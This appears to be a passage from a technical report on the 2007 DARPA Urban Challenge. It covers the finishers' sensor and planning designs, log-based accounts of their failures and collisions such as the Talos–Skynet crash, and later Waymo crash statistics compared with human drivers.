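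The behaviours sent their commands to "virtual actuators", and other software translated these for the vehicle's hardware. Hurdus examined the same approach in robots that play football. The approach lets programmers add a behaviour without rewriting the others, but it can make an action harder to trace to its cause, because the final command may be a compromise that no single behaviour produced. In Boss, by contrast, each component had its own job, such as choosing the lane or keeping the distance.

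### Talos and its distrust of the map

Odin depended on its map and GPS position, and a large GPS error put it partly off the road in the final. MIT built Talos to avoid that kind of failure. Leonard, How and colleagues point out in *A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle* (2008) that people drive well without GPS. Talos therefore recorded its sensor detections in a "local frame", coordinates it maintained by adding up its own measured movements. These coordinates drifted over a long drive but never jumped, so a kerb that Talos had just detected stayed in the right place relative to the car. The software used GPS mainly to find the general direction of the next waypoint, and as a fallback when it could find no markings or edges to follow.

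Talos used cameras to find painted lines both ahead and behind, because most city roads curve so gently that the lane behind is a good guide to the lane ahead. With this method, Talos completed course B of the qualifying event without any additions to DARPA's map. But MIT had solved a harder problem than the one DARPA set, because teams could improve the map by hand. For the final, one person at Stanford did this in three hours, using the aerial image to add about 400 points to the 629 in DARPA's file.

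The team planned to use many inexpensive sensors, according to its April 2007 report by Leonard, Barrett and colleagues. Talos ended up with 15 radars, 12 single-plane lidars, five cameras and a Velodyne, which the team bought midway through the project when money became available. Its computers had 40 processor cores and could draw 4,000 watts, so Talos carried a generator and a rooftop air conditioner.

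Having so many sensors gave some protection if one failed and helped to distinguish obstacles from rising ground. The software for the single-plane lidars accepted an obstacle only when two of them, at different heights, hit almost the same spot within 33 milliseconds. The team also tried a commercial camera system from Mobileye for tracking cars. It worked well for cars seen from the front or rear on motorways, but not for the many angles and sharp bends of the Urban Challenge.

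Talos used one motion planner for everything from following a lane to parking, whereas Boss and Junior each switched between two. Its method, called a rapidly exploring random tree, builds a tree of possible movements. The planner picks a random point, chooses a nearby branch, and simulates the vehicle driving from the end of that branch towards the point. If the drive is safe and allowed, it becomes a new branch. After many attempts, the tree spreads through the open space around the vehicle. The vehicle follows the best branch towards its goal while the planner keeps updating the tree.

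MIT's simulation included the controller that worked the steering and pedals, so each branch predicted the path Talos would take. To keep this prediction reliable, the team used a simple controller that did not switch modes or adjust itself while driving. A random tree can find a way through an arrangement of obstacles that nobody foresaw, but the plan depends on which random points are sampled in the time available, even on a straight, empty road where the right path is obvious.

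Leonard and colleagues encoded the rules of the road in a "navigator", which set short-term goals, and in restrictions on where the planner could drive. They were new to DARPA's races and wrote about 140,000 lines of code in all over 18 months.

### Skynet and Ben

Cornell's Skynet was a Chevrolet Tahoe, like Boss. According to *Team Cornell* (2007), the team's technical review, the group combined members and technology from a 2005 desert entry with specialists in probability, GPS, control and artificial intelligence. The team designed its own actuators and used cameras to improve Skynet's estimate of its position.

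Skynet's tracker had to match each measurement to a car. When two cars pass close together, a tracker that assigns each measurement to the nearest car may swap them. Skynet kept several possible sets of assignments, estimated the cars' movements under each, and dropped the sets that later measurements made unlikely.

Skynet's planner had three layers. The top layer chose the route, the middle one applied traffic law and chose manoeuvres, and the bottom one planned the path. Boss compared a set of ready-made paths, but Skynet's bottom layer solved a constrained optimisation problem. It started with one path and shifted the points along it to make the path smoother, subject to limits such as the distance from obstacles and how tightly a Tahoe can turn. This method can produce a very precise path, but it depends on a good starting path because small shifts can't move a path from one side of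 an obstacle to the other.

The Ben Franklin Racing Team, from the University of Pennsylvania and Lehigh University, had the fewest resources of the six finishers. By its own account, it built Ben in under a year for less than $250,000, and it was the only finisher without one of DARPA's development grants. Ben was a Toyota Prius with lidars and stereo cameras. Its software combined their readings into a map of its surroundings that remained usable despite gaps and errors in GPS. One planner chose the route, and another used the map to find a path to the next waypoint. Ben took over six hours to finish the course, which five other finalists, some with much more money, failed to complete.

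### What the designs had in common

| Vehicle | Main sensors | Reliance on the supplied map | Decisions | Path planner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boss | Lidar, radar | High, with roads traced by hand | State machines | Candidate paths in lanes, lattice search elsewhere | First |
| Junior | Lidar, radar | High, with points added by hand | State machine with 13 modes | Candidate paths on roads, hybrid A* elsewhere | Second |
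| Odin | Seven laser scanners | High | State machine, then command fusion | Search through simulated movements | Third |
| Talos | Lidar, radar, cameras | Low by design | Navigator that set goals and restrictions | Random tree for all driving | Fourth |
| Skynet | Lidar, radar, cameras | Moderate, with corrections from cameras | State-based program for traffic law | Constrained optimisation | Finished in over 6 hours |
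| Ben | Lidar, stereo cameras | Moderate, mainly for the route | Layered planners with hand-written rules | Path on a continually updated local map | Finished in over 6 hours |

All six finishers were modular systems that combined GPS with inertial sensors and relied mainly on lidar to find obstacles. They first chose a route on DARPA's map, then planned the exact path separately, and they replanned continually as new data arrived. Engineers wrote the traffic rules into each system's code.

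They also shared a weakness. The research summary *Tightly Integrated Perception and Planning in Intelligent Robotics* describes how small perception mistakes passed into the planners and caused near misses and minor accidents. In a modular system, the planner usually receives a list of objects or a map of obstacles and has few ways to detect a wrong entry.

Campbell, How and Murray (2010) compare the teams' approaches in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments: Approaches, Lessons, and Challenges*, drawing mainly on their work on the Cornell, MIT and Caltech entries. They wanted to explain what made city driving hard and what research it still needed, so their comparison is more useful for understanding the designs than for deciding which was best.

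### How much the vehicles learned from data

None of the six finishers is known to have used a learned planner. Where Junior's software used probabilities, such as the chance that a lane change would succeed, people had supplied the numbers. The particle filters in Junior and the Kalman filters in Boss updated their estimates of other cars as measurements came in, but this was not training, because the method did not change during the race.

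The clearest example of learning in the final comes from a vehicle that did not finish, Karlsruhe's AnnieWAY. It divided the ground into cells 15 centimetres across and used three measurements to judge whether each contained an obstacle. Kammel, Ziegler and colleagues describe these in *Team AnnieWAY’s Autonomous System for the DARPA Urban Challenge 2007*. The first was the difference in height between the highest and lowest laser points in the cell, which the vehicle compared with a fixed threshold, for example 15 centimetres. The other two were the number of laser points in the cell and the number of different laser beams that had hit it. A supervised learning algorithm, which learns from examples with known answers, produced the rule for converting each of these counts into evidence of an obstacle.

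The software then combined the three kinds of evidence in a weighted sum. So a small part of AnnieWAY's obstacle recognition was learned, but a hierarchical state machine still determined the car's response. Any other learning in the vehicles was probably also limited to perception.

### Whether design explains the ranking

The form of decision-making can't explain who finished, because teams that failed used the same form. AnnieWAY froze in its first mission. *Situational Reasoning for Road Driving*, by Du Toit, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, describes how Caltech's Alice also used a state machine to work out which traffic rules applied. Caltech's account of the qualifying rounds discusses shortcomings in its implementation. Virginia Tech's blog, Team Victor Tango (2007), listed Caltech among twelve teams that DARPA had cut by the end of October.

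The number of sensors doesn't explain the order either. Talos had 33 sensors for detecting its surroundings and finished more than an hour behind Odin, which had seven laser scanners. MIT's software also didn't guarantee a good result, since the IVS truck ran a version of it and did not complete a mission.

Money and experience fit the results somewhat better. Five finishers had DARPA grants, including the top four, though DARPA had picked the recipients for their promise. It chose from more than 60 proposals, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *C.U. Finalist for DARPA* (2006). Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, which took the first two places, had been the leading teams in the 2005 desert race. But further down, MIT's newcomers finished ahead of the more experienced Cornell team.

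Montemerlo and colleagues report that Junior drove 90.1 km in 4 hours 5 minutes, excluding pauses, at an average of 22.0 km/h. Boss averaged 22.5 km/h over about 85 km, which implies a time of 3 hours 47 minutes. That makes Boss 18 minutes quicker, close to the official margin of 19 minutes. At Junior's average speed, the extra 5 km would take about 14 minutes, so most of Boss's lead came from driving a shorter distance and little from driving faster.

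Junior was designed to accept detours to avoid left turns, which may explain some of the extra distance. Other possible causes are the missions, which DARPA set separately for each team, and differences in how the two teams measured distance. Boss's route was not especially efficient, since its mistakes added about two miles. The figures don't support crediting the win to a better motion planner, and differences in how the two vehicles handled traffic could account for only a few minutes of Boss's winning margin.

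Testing probably mattered too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of design. Junior's merging thresholds were set by tuning, and a few more weeks of practice with faster traffic might have corrected them. Talos and Skynet lost time when they collided, so their finishing places are a poor measure of how Talos's random tree compares with Skynet's constrained optimisation.

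## Failures and collisions recorded in the vehicles' logs

Tartan Racing and several other teams logged their vehicles' data and could replay a mistake to look for its cause. The accounts based on these logs explain in detail why a vehicle made a particular mistake, but they can't show how often such mistakes would happen. The teams chose which incidents to describe, and nobody counted the similar situations that caused no trouble.

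### How the team tested Boss

Boss made mistakes at Victorville despite extensive testing. Tartan Racing had two test vehicles, a simulator and sites in three states. The developers tried each new algorithm in simulation or replay, then on a vehicle, and finally in a regular test of the whole system. Urmson and colleagues count 65 days of these system tests between February and October 2007. The team covered less than 16 km in the February tests, but in the first three weeks of October Boss drove more than 1,500 km by itself, about half of its total.

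The team kept a playbook of 250 practice scenarios, from stopping at a stop sign to getting through a jammed intersection. Each entry described how Boss should behave, how important the situation was and how thoroughly the team had tested it. The team usually tested once a week, and daily before the site visit and the qualifying event. The test operator told the developers about any problems immediately after each test, and a written report followed within 48 hours.

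The team also ran endurance tests of at least six hours or 60 miles, which could reveal faults that a short scenario would miss. In one test, Boss lost all power in the Tahoe's own electrical system. A 2-millimetre gash in a signal wire caused the failure, which the team thought could have ended Boss's race.

Most of the mistakes that Boss still made at Victorville needed two or three unusual conditions at once.

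### Boss's mistakes at the qualifying event

On course A, Boss stopped at a corner for about 20 seconds, then drove over the centre line for a while before returning to its lane. The team had got the shape of the inner lanes wrong when it redrew the map from aerial images. The error did not affect Boss's own steering, but the software also used those lanes to predict where other cars would go, and it predicted that they were coming into Boss's lane. With a concrete barrier on the other side, the remaining space looked too narrow, so Boss stood still until its recovery system took over.

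On course C, Boss got two wheels onto a kerb while turning round at a blocked road, and raised a cloud of dust as it backed off. The software recorded the dust as an obstacle in front, while an overhanging branch seemed to block the way back. The false obstacle would normally have disappeared from the map when the dust settled, but it was on the edge of the sensors' blind spot, where the software never cleared obstacles. That rule makes sense for a real post that the sensors can no longer detect. Boss turned its wheels back and forth for about a minute before it had moved enough to confirm that the space was empty. The team then removed the rule.

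On course B, Boss came up behind two cars parked at the edge of the road. The motion planner's settings were too cautious, so it found no room to pass within the lane, and recovery began. A bug placed the recovery goal about 30 metres behind Boss, which started to reverse. DARPA paused Boss, which happened to clear the recovery system's memory. When Boss set off again, the planner failed at the same two cars, but this time the recovery goal was on the road ahead.

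### Boss's mistakes in the final

Boss stopped for a long time at a bumpy exit from a dirt road. Its Velodyne lidar was slightly out of calibration, which on the sloping ground caused the software to record the road surface as an obstacle. Boss switched to its car-park planner to find a way round. Each small movement shifted the false obstacles, so the planner kept changing its path until Boss was on the paved road.

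Later, Boss met a driverless vehicle that was slightly over the centre line, but not far enough that Boss needed to avoid it. The vehicle partly hid its chase car, and the tracker briefly misjudged the heading of the oncoming traffic. The software predicted that a vehicle was about to enter Boss's lane, so Boss braked and swerved towards a concrete wall. At that moment DARPA paused the whole course because of a problem elsewhere. When the pause ended, the planner calculated that Boss was too close to the wall to move safely. Boss turned its wheels almost on the spot for about a minute, until its estimate of its own position shifted sideways by about 2 centimetres and the planner found a path. Urmson and colleagues write that Boss had almost become "irrevocably stuck".

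Boss lost the most time to a bug in its planner. Before searching for a path, the planner checked whether another object occupied the goal, which would make a search pointless, but it did not update the positions of moving vehicles first. While Boss was queuing behind a vehicle at a stop line, the planner's first attempt to find a path forward failed. The vehicle then drove off, but the check kept using its old position, so every later attempt failed too. The recovery system eventually triggered a U-turn, and the detour added 2.7 km. At Boss's average speed that took about seven minutes, more than a third of its winning margin.

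### How Talos and Skynet collided

About four and a half hours into the race, MIT's Talos and Cornell's Skynet collided at low speed where a road joined the Main Circuit. Oren (2007) wrote in the eyewitness report *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007* that Skynet had stalled and that a team member blamed a bug in the throttle controller. The two teams later compared their logs and reached a different explanation, which Fletcher and colleagues describe in detail. Both teams wrote the study, so neither could easily blame the other.

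Skynet reached the junction first. Its software had defined the lane by joining DARPA's GPS points with straight lines. This worked on straight roads and gentle bends, but in a sharp turn it cut off part of the real lane, and concrete barriers took up much of the rest. The planner would not produce a path outside the lane it had been given, so Skynet had to drive close to the barriers. Some of its lidars and radars gave more false readings within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. Skynet braked whenever a small error made the gap look too narrow, which happened several times at that corner during the race.

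This time, Skynet had moved about two car lengths into the junction when its tracker assigned some measurements to the wrong object, creating a phantom obstacle in the lane. Skynet braked hard. The tracker deleted the phantom after about two seconds, but the planner had tightened its limits in response. It kept them tight long enough to declare the lane blocked and start its recovery procedure, and Skynet reversed almost to the stop line.

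Skynet then tried the turn again, ignoring small obstacles. Small lidar errors again made the path seem impossible, so the planner also dropped the lane limits, but still found no way past the barriers. The programmers had forbidden a second reversal at this stage to prevent an endless loop, so Skynet waited in the junction and started a timer. After several minutes it would have reset its obstacle map.

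Talos, meanwhile, had been waiting behind Skynet's chase car, where the road had just narrowed from two lanes to one. Where two lanes ran side by side, Talos's software cleared the strip between them on its map so that no false barrier remained. A bug made it continue clearing that strip after the second lane had ended, which left the remaining lane 3 metres too wide on the left. With the correct width, Talos would have stayed in the queue. Instead, it drove past the chase car as it would a car parked beside a wide road. Talos stopped when Skynet reversed onto the point Talos was heading for, then drove up to the stop line after Skynet moved forward again.

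Talos checked for traffic coming from the left, detected none and set off. Skynet was still in the junction, but Talos's software did not identify vehicles. It classed an object as moving only if it was travelling faster than 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) and treated anything slower as a fixed obstacle. Talos left a gap in front of and behind such obstacles on roads but not in junctions, where its programmers expected them to be signposts, traffic islands or trees. The planner therefore chose a path close round Skynet's left side, then a right turn into the lane beyond.

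Just as Talos pulled out, a slight change in the sensor data made Skynet's path seem clear, and Skynet moved off at about 1.5 metres per second. Its planner ignored Talos, which was outside the lane as Skynet's software had drawn it and not yet in Skynet's way. Skynet's side lidars scanned vertically and provided no speed data. Skynet was also moving too slowly for Talos to predict its path. If Skynet had been moving faster than 3 metres per second, Talos would have marked the area in front of it as off limits and given way.

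| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 second before contact | Talos enters the view of Skynet's front lidars, and Skynet starts to track it as a moving object |
| 0.55 seconds before | Talos's planner has no safe path left |
| 0.5 seconds before | Talos is too close for Skynet to track, so Skynet's software assumes it is continuing as before |
| 0.4 seconds before | Talos is coasting, and DARPA pauses it |
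| Contact | Talos is moving at 1.5 metres per second |
| 0.75 seconds after | Talos comes to rest |

Talos's emergency plan combined the hardest possible braking with the steering from its last usable path. That path turned right, so Talos kept turning towards Skynet as it braked. Stopping from its speed of about 2 metres per second takes 0.4 seconds at a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, so the 0.55 seconds available left only about 0.15 seconds for the software and brakes to respond. Skynet did not brake or steer before the contact. Both vehicles had only minor scrapes and went on to finish.

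### Three causes and the proposed remedies

Fletcher and colleagues treat the extra-wide lane as an ordinary bug that better testing would have caught. Apart from this bug, they attribute the collision to three weaknesses they expected to be harder to fix.

One difficulty was grouping sensor readings into objects, and the two teams had accepted opposite errors. Skynet's tracker used a single assignment of readings to objects, so it sometimes produced phantom objects. MIT set a high speed threshold for classifying objects as moving, to avoid mistaking stationary ones for moving ones. As a lidar moves past a gap between two obstacles, it detects a different patch of the wall behind them at each moment, and the patch appears to move. The threshold removed many such errors, but it also prevented real cars at parking speed from being classified as moving.

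Until June 2007, MIT's software tried to recognise cars by their size and position. In one test it briefly lost track of a waiting car, registered it as a new arrival and sent Talos out of turn. In response, the team stopped classifying objects as vehicles. Boss's stop-line method handled the same problem while still tracking cars.

Fletcher and colleagues suggest combining evidence of movement with software that recognises vehicles. They tried a vehicle detector on Talos's recordings of the collision. It found both Skynet and the chase car, but only in a fraction of the camera frames, and it also falsely detected vehicles among the trees. Using such a detector in 2007 to help Talos recognise slow cars would therefore have brought back some of the errors that MIT had tried to avoid.

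The second weakness was that neither vehicle anticipated what the other might do. Even recognising Skynet as a car would not have shown whether it was broken down or about to move. People often settle such situations by eye contact. DARPA's traffic drivers could not do this with a driverless vehicle, so they watched its front wheels for signs of where it would go. The study proposes that vehicles broadcast their planned movements by radio and make very cautious assumptions about any vehicle that does not. This would help less while many cars lacked the equipment or sent inaccurate data, and in war an enemy could block the signals.

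The third weakness was that both planners gave too much weight to lane boundaries and too little to the distance from other vehicles. The teams had tuned them to get into a lane quickly because heavy oncoming traffic on course A of the qualifying event required it. The collision happened on a one-way road, so Talos didn't need to get into its lane quickly to avoid oncoming traffic. Fletcher and colleagues recommend ranking the constraints so that a vehicle may cross a lane boundary in an emergency to avoid a collision. They also want maps to show where oncoming traffic is possible and where a car can use the shoulder, provided the maps are accurate enough for safety decisions.

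### Seven encounters between driverless vehicles

Fletcher and colleagues used the race-day webcast and vehicle logs to list the collisions and close calls between contestants:

| Time into the race | Vehicles | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h | Skynet, XAV-250, Ben | Skynet pulled out to pass a queue and met two oncoming vehicles, one after the other | DARPA paused Skynet, and the others got past |
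| 1 h 30 min | Ben, Knight Rider | Ben moved into a lane where Knight Rider had just stopped | DARPA paused Ben |
| 2 h | Caroline, Talos | Caroline turned left across Talos's path | Talos made an emergency stop, and DARPA paused both |
| 3 h | Caroline, Talos | The vehicles drove towards each other in an open area | Collision |
| 4 h | Odin, Talos | Both stopped at an intersection, then entered it together | Talos braked and swerved |
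| 4 h 30 min | Skynet, Talos | Talos cut in front of Skynet as Skynet moved off | Collision |
| 5 h 20 min | Ben, Talos | Talos turned left in front of Ben as Ben moved off | Ben stopped |

Talos was in five of the seven encounters, but this does not show that it was the most dangerous vehicle. MIT helped compile the list and had all of Talos's logs, so it was more likely to find Talos's close calls than those of other vehicles. For example, the list omits Boss's swerve towards the wall, even though an oncoming contestant was involved.

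The list contains two collisions, whereas Urmson and colleagues count "only one vehicle-to-vehicle collision" and report no damage. Oren also called the contact between Talos and Skynet the first of the event. But *Caroline* (2014), the Braunschweig team's account of its vehicle, confirms that Caroline and Talos collided earlier, so two is the better count. That collision did cause damage. It bent the rod that held Caroline's front laser scanners, and DARPA retired Caroline soon afterwards.

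The Braunschweig team considered the question of fault unresolved because it had no detailed logs of the moment. Talos was heading for an exit on its left and planned to pass Caroline on that side. Leonard and colleagues did not know why Caroline failed to use the free space on Talos's right. According to *Caroline*, the vehicle's software applied its behaviour for a field of obstacles and pulled to the vehicle's own right. Because the two vehicles were face to face, Talos's left was Caroline's right, so both were probably steering into the same gap. Caroline was moving so slowly that Talos treated it as a fixed obstacle and kept planning new paths round it until there was no longer room to stop.

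Talos's close calls with Odin and Ben had a simpler cause. Like Boss, Talos estimated when an approaching vehicle would arrive from its distance and speed. A car 20 metres away travelling at 5 metres per second will arrive in 4 seconds. If it slows to 0.5 metres per second, the estimate rises to 40 seconds, and if it stops, the estimate becomes infinite. Odin and Ben each stopped at the intersection, so Talos calculated that neither would ever arrive and set off. In each case, the other vehicle then moved too. The formula works well for cars that keep going, but it doesn't account for the fact that a car that has stopped to look is quite likely to start again.

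People were partly responsible for the close call between Ben and Knight Rider. Knight Rider had become separated from its chase car, and DARPA paused it so the chase car could catch up. The officials expected Ben to drive past in the other lane, but Ben had already checked that there was enough space and begun to change lanes.

In the first encounter, Skynet had followed the rules. It had waited behind a stationary queue and was far enough from the intersection to overtake legally. It then met the XAV-250 coming round the corner. McBride and colleagues say their truck slowed down and took evasive action, while Fletcher and colleagues report that DARPA paused both vehicles. Both accounts may be true, but pauses make it hard to tell what the software would have achieved alone. When Ben's chase car had to pass Skynet a little later, its driver drove onto the kerb, although there was enough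 room on the road. The driver evidently allowed for Skynet moving, which Talos's software did not do three and a half hours later.

### How separate faults combined

In many of these incidents, rules that worked separately failed when combined. Skynet's planner was meant to stay in its lane, treat a long-lasting obstacle as a blockage and reverse only once. Together, these rules left Skynet stopped in a junction because of a phantom obstacle that had lasted two seconds.

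Talos had similar trouble on its second attempt at course C. After it turned round at a blocked road, a poor estimate of the lane delayed it during a second turn. After a long wait, the software relaxed the lane limits, as designed, but another timer ran out while Talos was completing the turn. The software therefore marked the road Talos was on as blocked and chose the original route again. With the limits still relaxed, Talos drove over kerbs, behind DARPA's observation tent and round the barrier, until officials intervened.

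Talos, MIT's car, got stuck twice in the final because of a conflict between its sensor data and its map. Where the two differed on the position of a lane, the software used the sensor data, but it took the boundary of each car park from the map and treated it as a fence. Beside one car park, the map showed a lane 12 feet wide, but the real road was more than 30 feet wide and extended across the mapped boundary. The software moved the lane to match the real edge of the road, so the imaginary fence lay across Talos's path. Each time, Talos made no progress for 80 seconds before the software ignored the fence.

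Programmers also added rules to deal with known errors, but these rules could fail too. Talos's software sometimes mistook the top of a hill for a kerb across the road, so MIT made it discard any kerb that ran straight across. The final included a steep dirt road that was higher in the middle than at the sides, which made the false kerbs appear as two diagonal lines that the rule did not discard. Talos had to drive this road three times in its third mission and repeatedly stood still for 30 seconds, until the software allowed it to cross kerbs.

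Not every failure fits this pattern. The out-of-date positions in Boss's planner and the recovery goal 30 metres behind it were programming errors, and the wrong lane shape on course A was a mapping error. But all three caused trouble only in combination with another condition, such as a failed first plan or a barrier at the edge of the lane, which helps explain why months of testing did not reveal them.

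### Whether the rules or the perception failed

Three of Boss's six incidents began with perception errors involving the dust, the misread road surface and the misjudged heading. One began with the map, two with the planning software, and none with a wrong traffic rule. Perception errors also led to Skynet stopping in the junction, and Talos could not reliably detect a car moving at walking pace. With an accurate list of objects and their speeds, Talos would probably have given way when Skynet moved off.

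But better perception would not have removed every cause. Skynet's lane would still have been too narrow in the turn, because its programmers had chosen to join the GPS points with straight lines. Talos's formula would still have predicted that a stopped car would never arrive, even if the car's speed had been measured perfectly. In both cases people had described the road or other drivers wrongly, which is more direct evidence against hand-written rules than a phantom obstacle is.

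Sharp limits made both kinds of fault worse. Boss could not move until its estimated position changed by 2 centimetres, and Skynet pulled out in front of Talos because of a similarly small change in its sensor data. In each case, a path was either allowed or forbidden. Engineers can avoid some of these problems without training a planner, by relying more on the gradual penalties that Boss and Talos already used to compare paths. The logs are therefore evidence against sharp limits, but not against all hand-written planning.

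Teams also had difficulty choosing parameter values. On course A, Caroline waited too long to merge, and the judges asked for bolder driving. The team changed some parameters, and on the next attempt Caroline failed to give way to oncoming traffic. After another change, it completed about eight good laps. A late change made MIT's Talos wait for a 13-second gap in traffic, and it completed only seven laps in 24 minutes. With a 9-second gap, and paths prepared while it waited, it completed ten laps in 12 minutes. A learned planner would also have to balance caution against delay, but it could use more information about the situation than a rule with a single threshold.

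Learning would not by itself have been a safe alternative. On another run on course A, Caroline left its intended route at a corner where concrete met tar. According to *Caroline*, the adaptive software had picked up the difference in colour and steered towards ground that looked like the road it had been on. A learned planner in Talos would have received the same incorrect information that Skynet was a fixed obstacle, unless the team had also trained it on the raw sensor data.

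The teams had also had little chance to practise with one another's vehicles. In MIT's simulator, other cars followed fixed paths, and in Braunschweig's they followed set routes or were controlled by a person at a keyboard. Talos generally drove well among human drivers, who could adapt to it, but had problems with other driverless vehicles at low speed. Leonard and colleagues had considered simulating several copies of Talos on the same course but decided they did not have time. They later thought that such a simulation might have exposed the problems before the race.

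## What driving on public roads has shown since 2007

Even simulating several copies of Talos would not have shown how well a driverless car copes with ordinary traffic. Since 2007, driverless cars have covered hundreds of millions of miles on public roads. These cars differ too much from Boss for their record to prove its software right or wrong, but the record shows how much the closed course differed from real traffic.

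### The problems Boss's developers left open

In 2008, Urmson and colleagues described several problems that remained to be solved before a car like Boss could drive in a city. The Velodyne lidar was nearly adequate, but its resolution was too coarse at long range and it was too unwieldy for a commercial car. Boss also represented the world crudely, treating other vehicles as moving rectangles. The team had no way to prove that a whole vehicle was safe, and it expected its practice scenarios to be too weak a test for a vehicle on the market.

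Urmson and colleagues also described driving as a social activity. Drivers use gestures and eye contact, especially when traffic can flow only if somebody breaks the normal rules. A driverless car would have to understand these signals to fit in completely, though the team thought it might be enough if people adapted to the machines.

### How little 510 kilometres can prove

The six finishers drove about 85 km each, or 510 km (317 miles) in all. To judge that distance, it helps to know how far people drive between crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted crashes by human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Leaving out freeways, these drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the years studied between 2021 and 2024. Each vehicle in a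 crash counts separately:

| Type of crash | Vehicles driven by people | Average distance between crashes | Multiple of the finishers' 317 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any police-reported crash | 900,509 | 247,000 miles | 780 |
| Crash with a nonfatal injury | 330,541 | 672,000 miles | 2,100 |
| Fatal crash | 4,895 | 45 million miles | 143,000 |

Average human drivers would have about a 99.9 percent chance of covering 317 miles without a police-reported crash, and vehicles that crashed 100 times as often would still have an 88 percent chance. A race without a crash is therefore little evidence that a vehicle drives well.

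A vehicle must drive 740,000 miles without a police-reported crash before one can conclude with 95 percent confidence that it has such crashes less often than people do. That is about three times the average distance people drive between such crashes, and all six finishers would have to repeat the final more than 2,300 times to cover it. For fatal crashes, the distance is 136 million miles.

Talos had two collisions during the 2007 race, one of them with Skynet. Counting that one for both cars, the finishers had one collision for every 106 miles they drove. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, reported 372 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or one every 134,000 miles, at a time when companies had to report almost any contact. The ratio of more than a thousand to one is very rough, because the 2007 figure rests on only two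 events, both between driverless prototypes. But it suggests that the finishers were far from ready for public roads.

### From a research project to a taxi service

Google began its self-driving car project in 2009. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) dates the first public driverless taxi service to 2020 in Phoenix, 13 years after the Urban Challenge. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024.

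Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020, more than 230 times the combined distance of the Urban Challenge finishers. In 2024 they drove 20.9 million miles there, 13.5 million in San Francisco and 5 million in Los Angeles. Their total reached 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 271.3 million by June 2026, according to Waymo. The cars drove more than four-fifths of those miles in 2025 and 2026.

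By November 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 US cities (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Its fleet had 4,488 vehicles (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The service is still concentrated in a few places. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in San Antonio and Denver (reproduced in Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

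Waymo's weekly rides have also grown, from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. State data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, show 1,528,823 rides in California alone in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. The cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove.

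Other companies are harder to assess. Amazon's Zoox has launched a service in Las Vegas, and driverless taxis also run in China, but in its study IIHS found that only Waymo published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Tesla had driven about 380,000 miles without a driver by late July 2026, according to 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese report based on reporting by the news site Electrek. Human drivers would average one or two police-reported crashes over that distance, so even a record of no crashes would not yet show that Tesla's cars were safer.

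These services drive under chosen conditions, as the 2007 teams did. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's crash data come only from urban roads mapped in advance. Boss's developers had recommended such mapping.

### Counting crashes fairly

A company with a driverless fleet must report minor contacts that a human driver would never mention to the police. Americans fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. Comparing raw crash counts would therefore make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

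Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by reading the companies' descriptions of each incident. They started with 1,692 federal records and removed duplicates and events that did not qualify, which left 736 crashes. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three reviewers had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes and counted all of them.

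Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same cities and years was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 75 percent).

The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. If all 372 of Waymo's driverless crashes had counted, its rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, well above the human one. The records show police involvement in 16 percent of the crashes the researchers rejected. If the same share applied to Waymo's 308 rejected crashes, adding those with police involvement would bring its total to roughly 113, or 2.3 per million miles, which is still about 44 percent below the human rate.

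Waymo's researchers instead concentrate on crashes that cause an injury or set off an airbag, which people are more likely to report. Their peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers covered 7.1 million miles in 2024 and 56.7 million in 2025. According to Jang's summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the first found 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes than for human drivers. The company now updates the comparison on its website and publishes the underlying data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

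In the latest update, to June 2026, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for its human benchmark. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo had about 182 such crashes, 82 percent fewer than the roughly 1,023 expected at the benchmark rate. It also had 82 percent fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle than the benchmark, and 95 percent fewer with a serious or fatal injury (roughly 3, compared with an expected 58).

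### How much depends on the benchmark

Waymo starts from police records for the counties it serves, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it adjusts for the estimated 32 percent that nobody reports. Teoh and colleagues instead use the average for the whole urban area and don't adjust for unreported crashes.

| Area | Waymo's driverless miles to June 2026 | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's human benchmark | Human rate in Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 |
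|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | Not studied |
| All areas | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1.49 |

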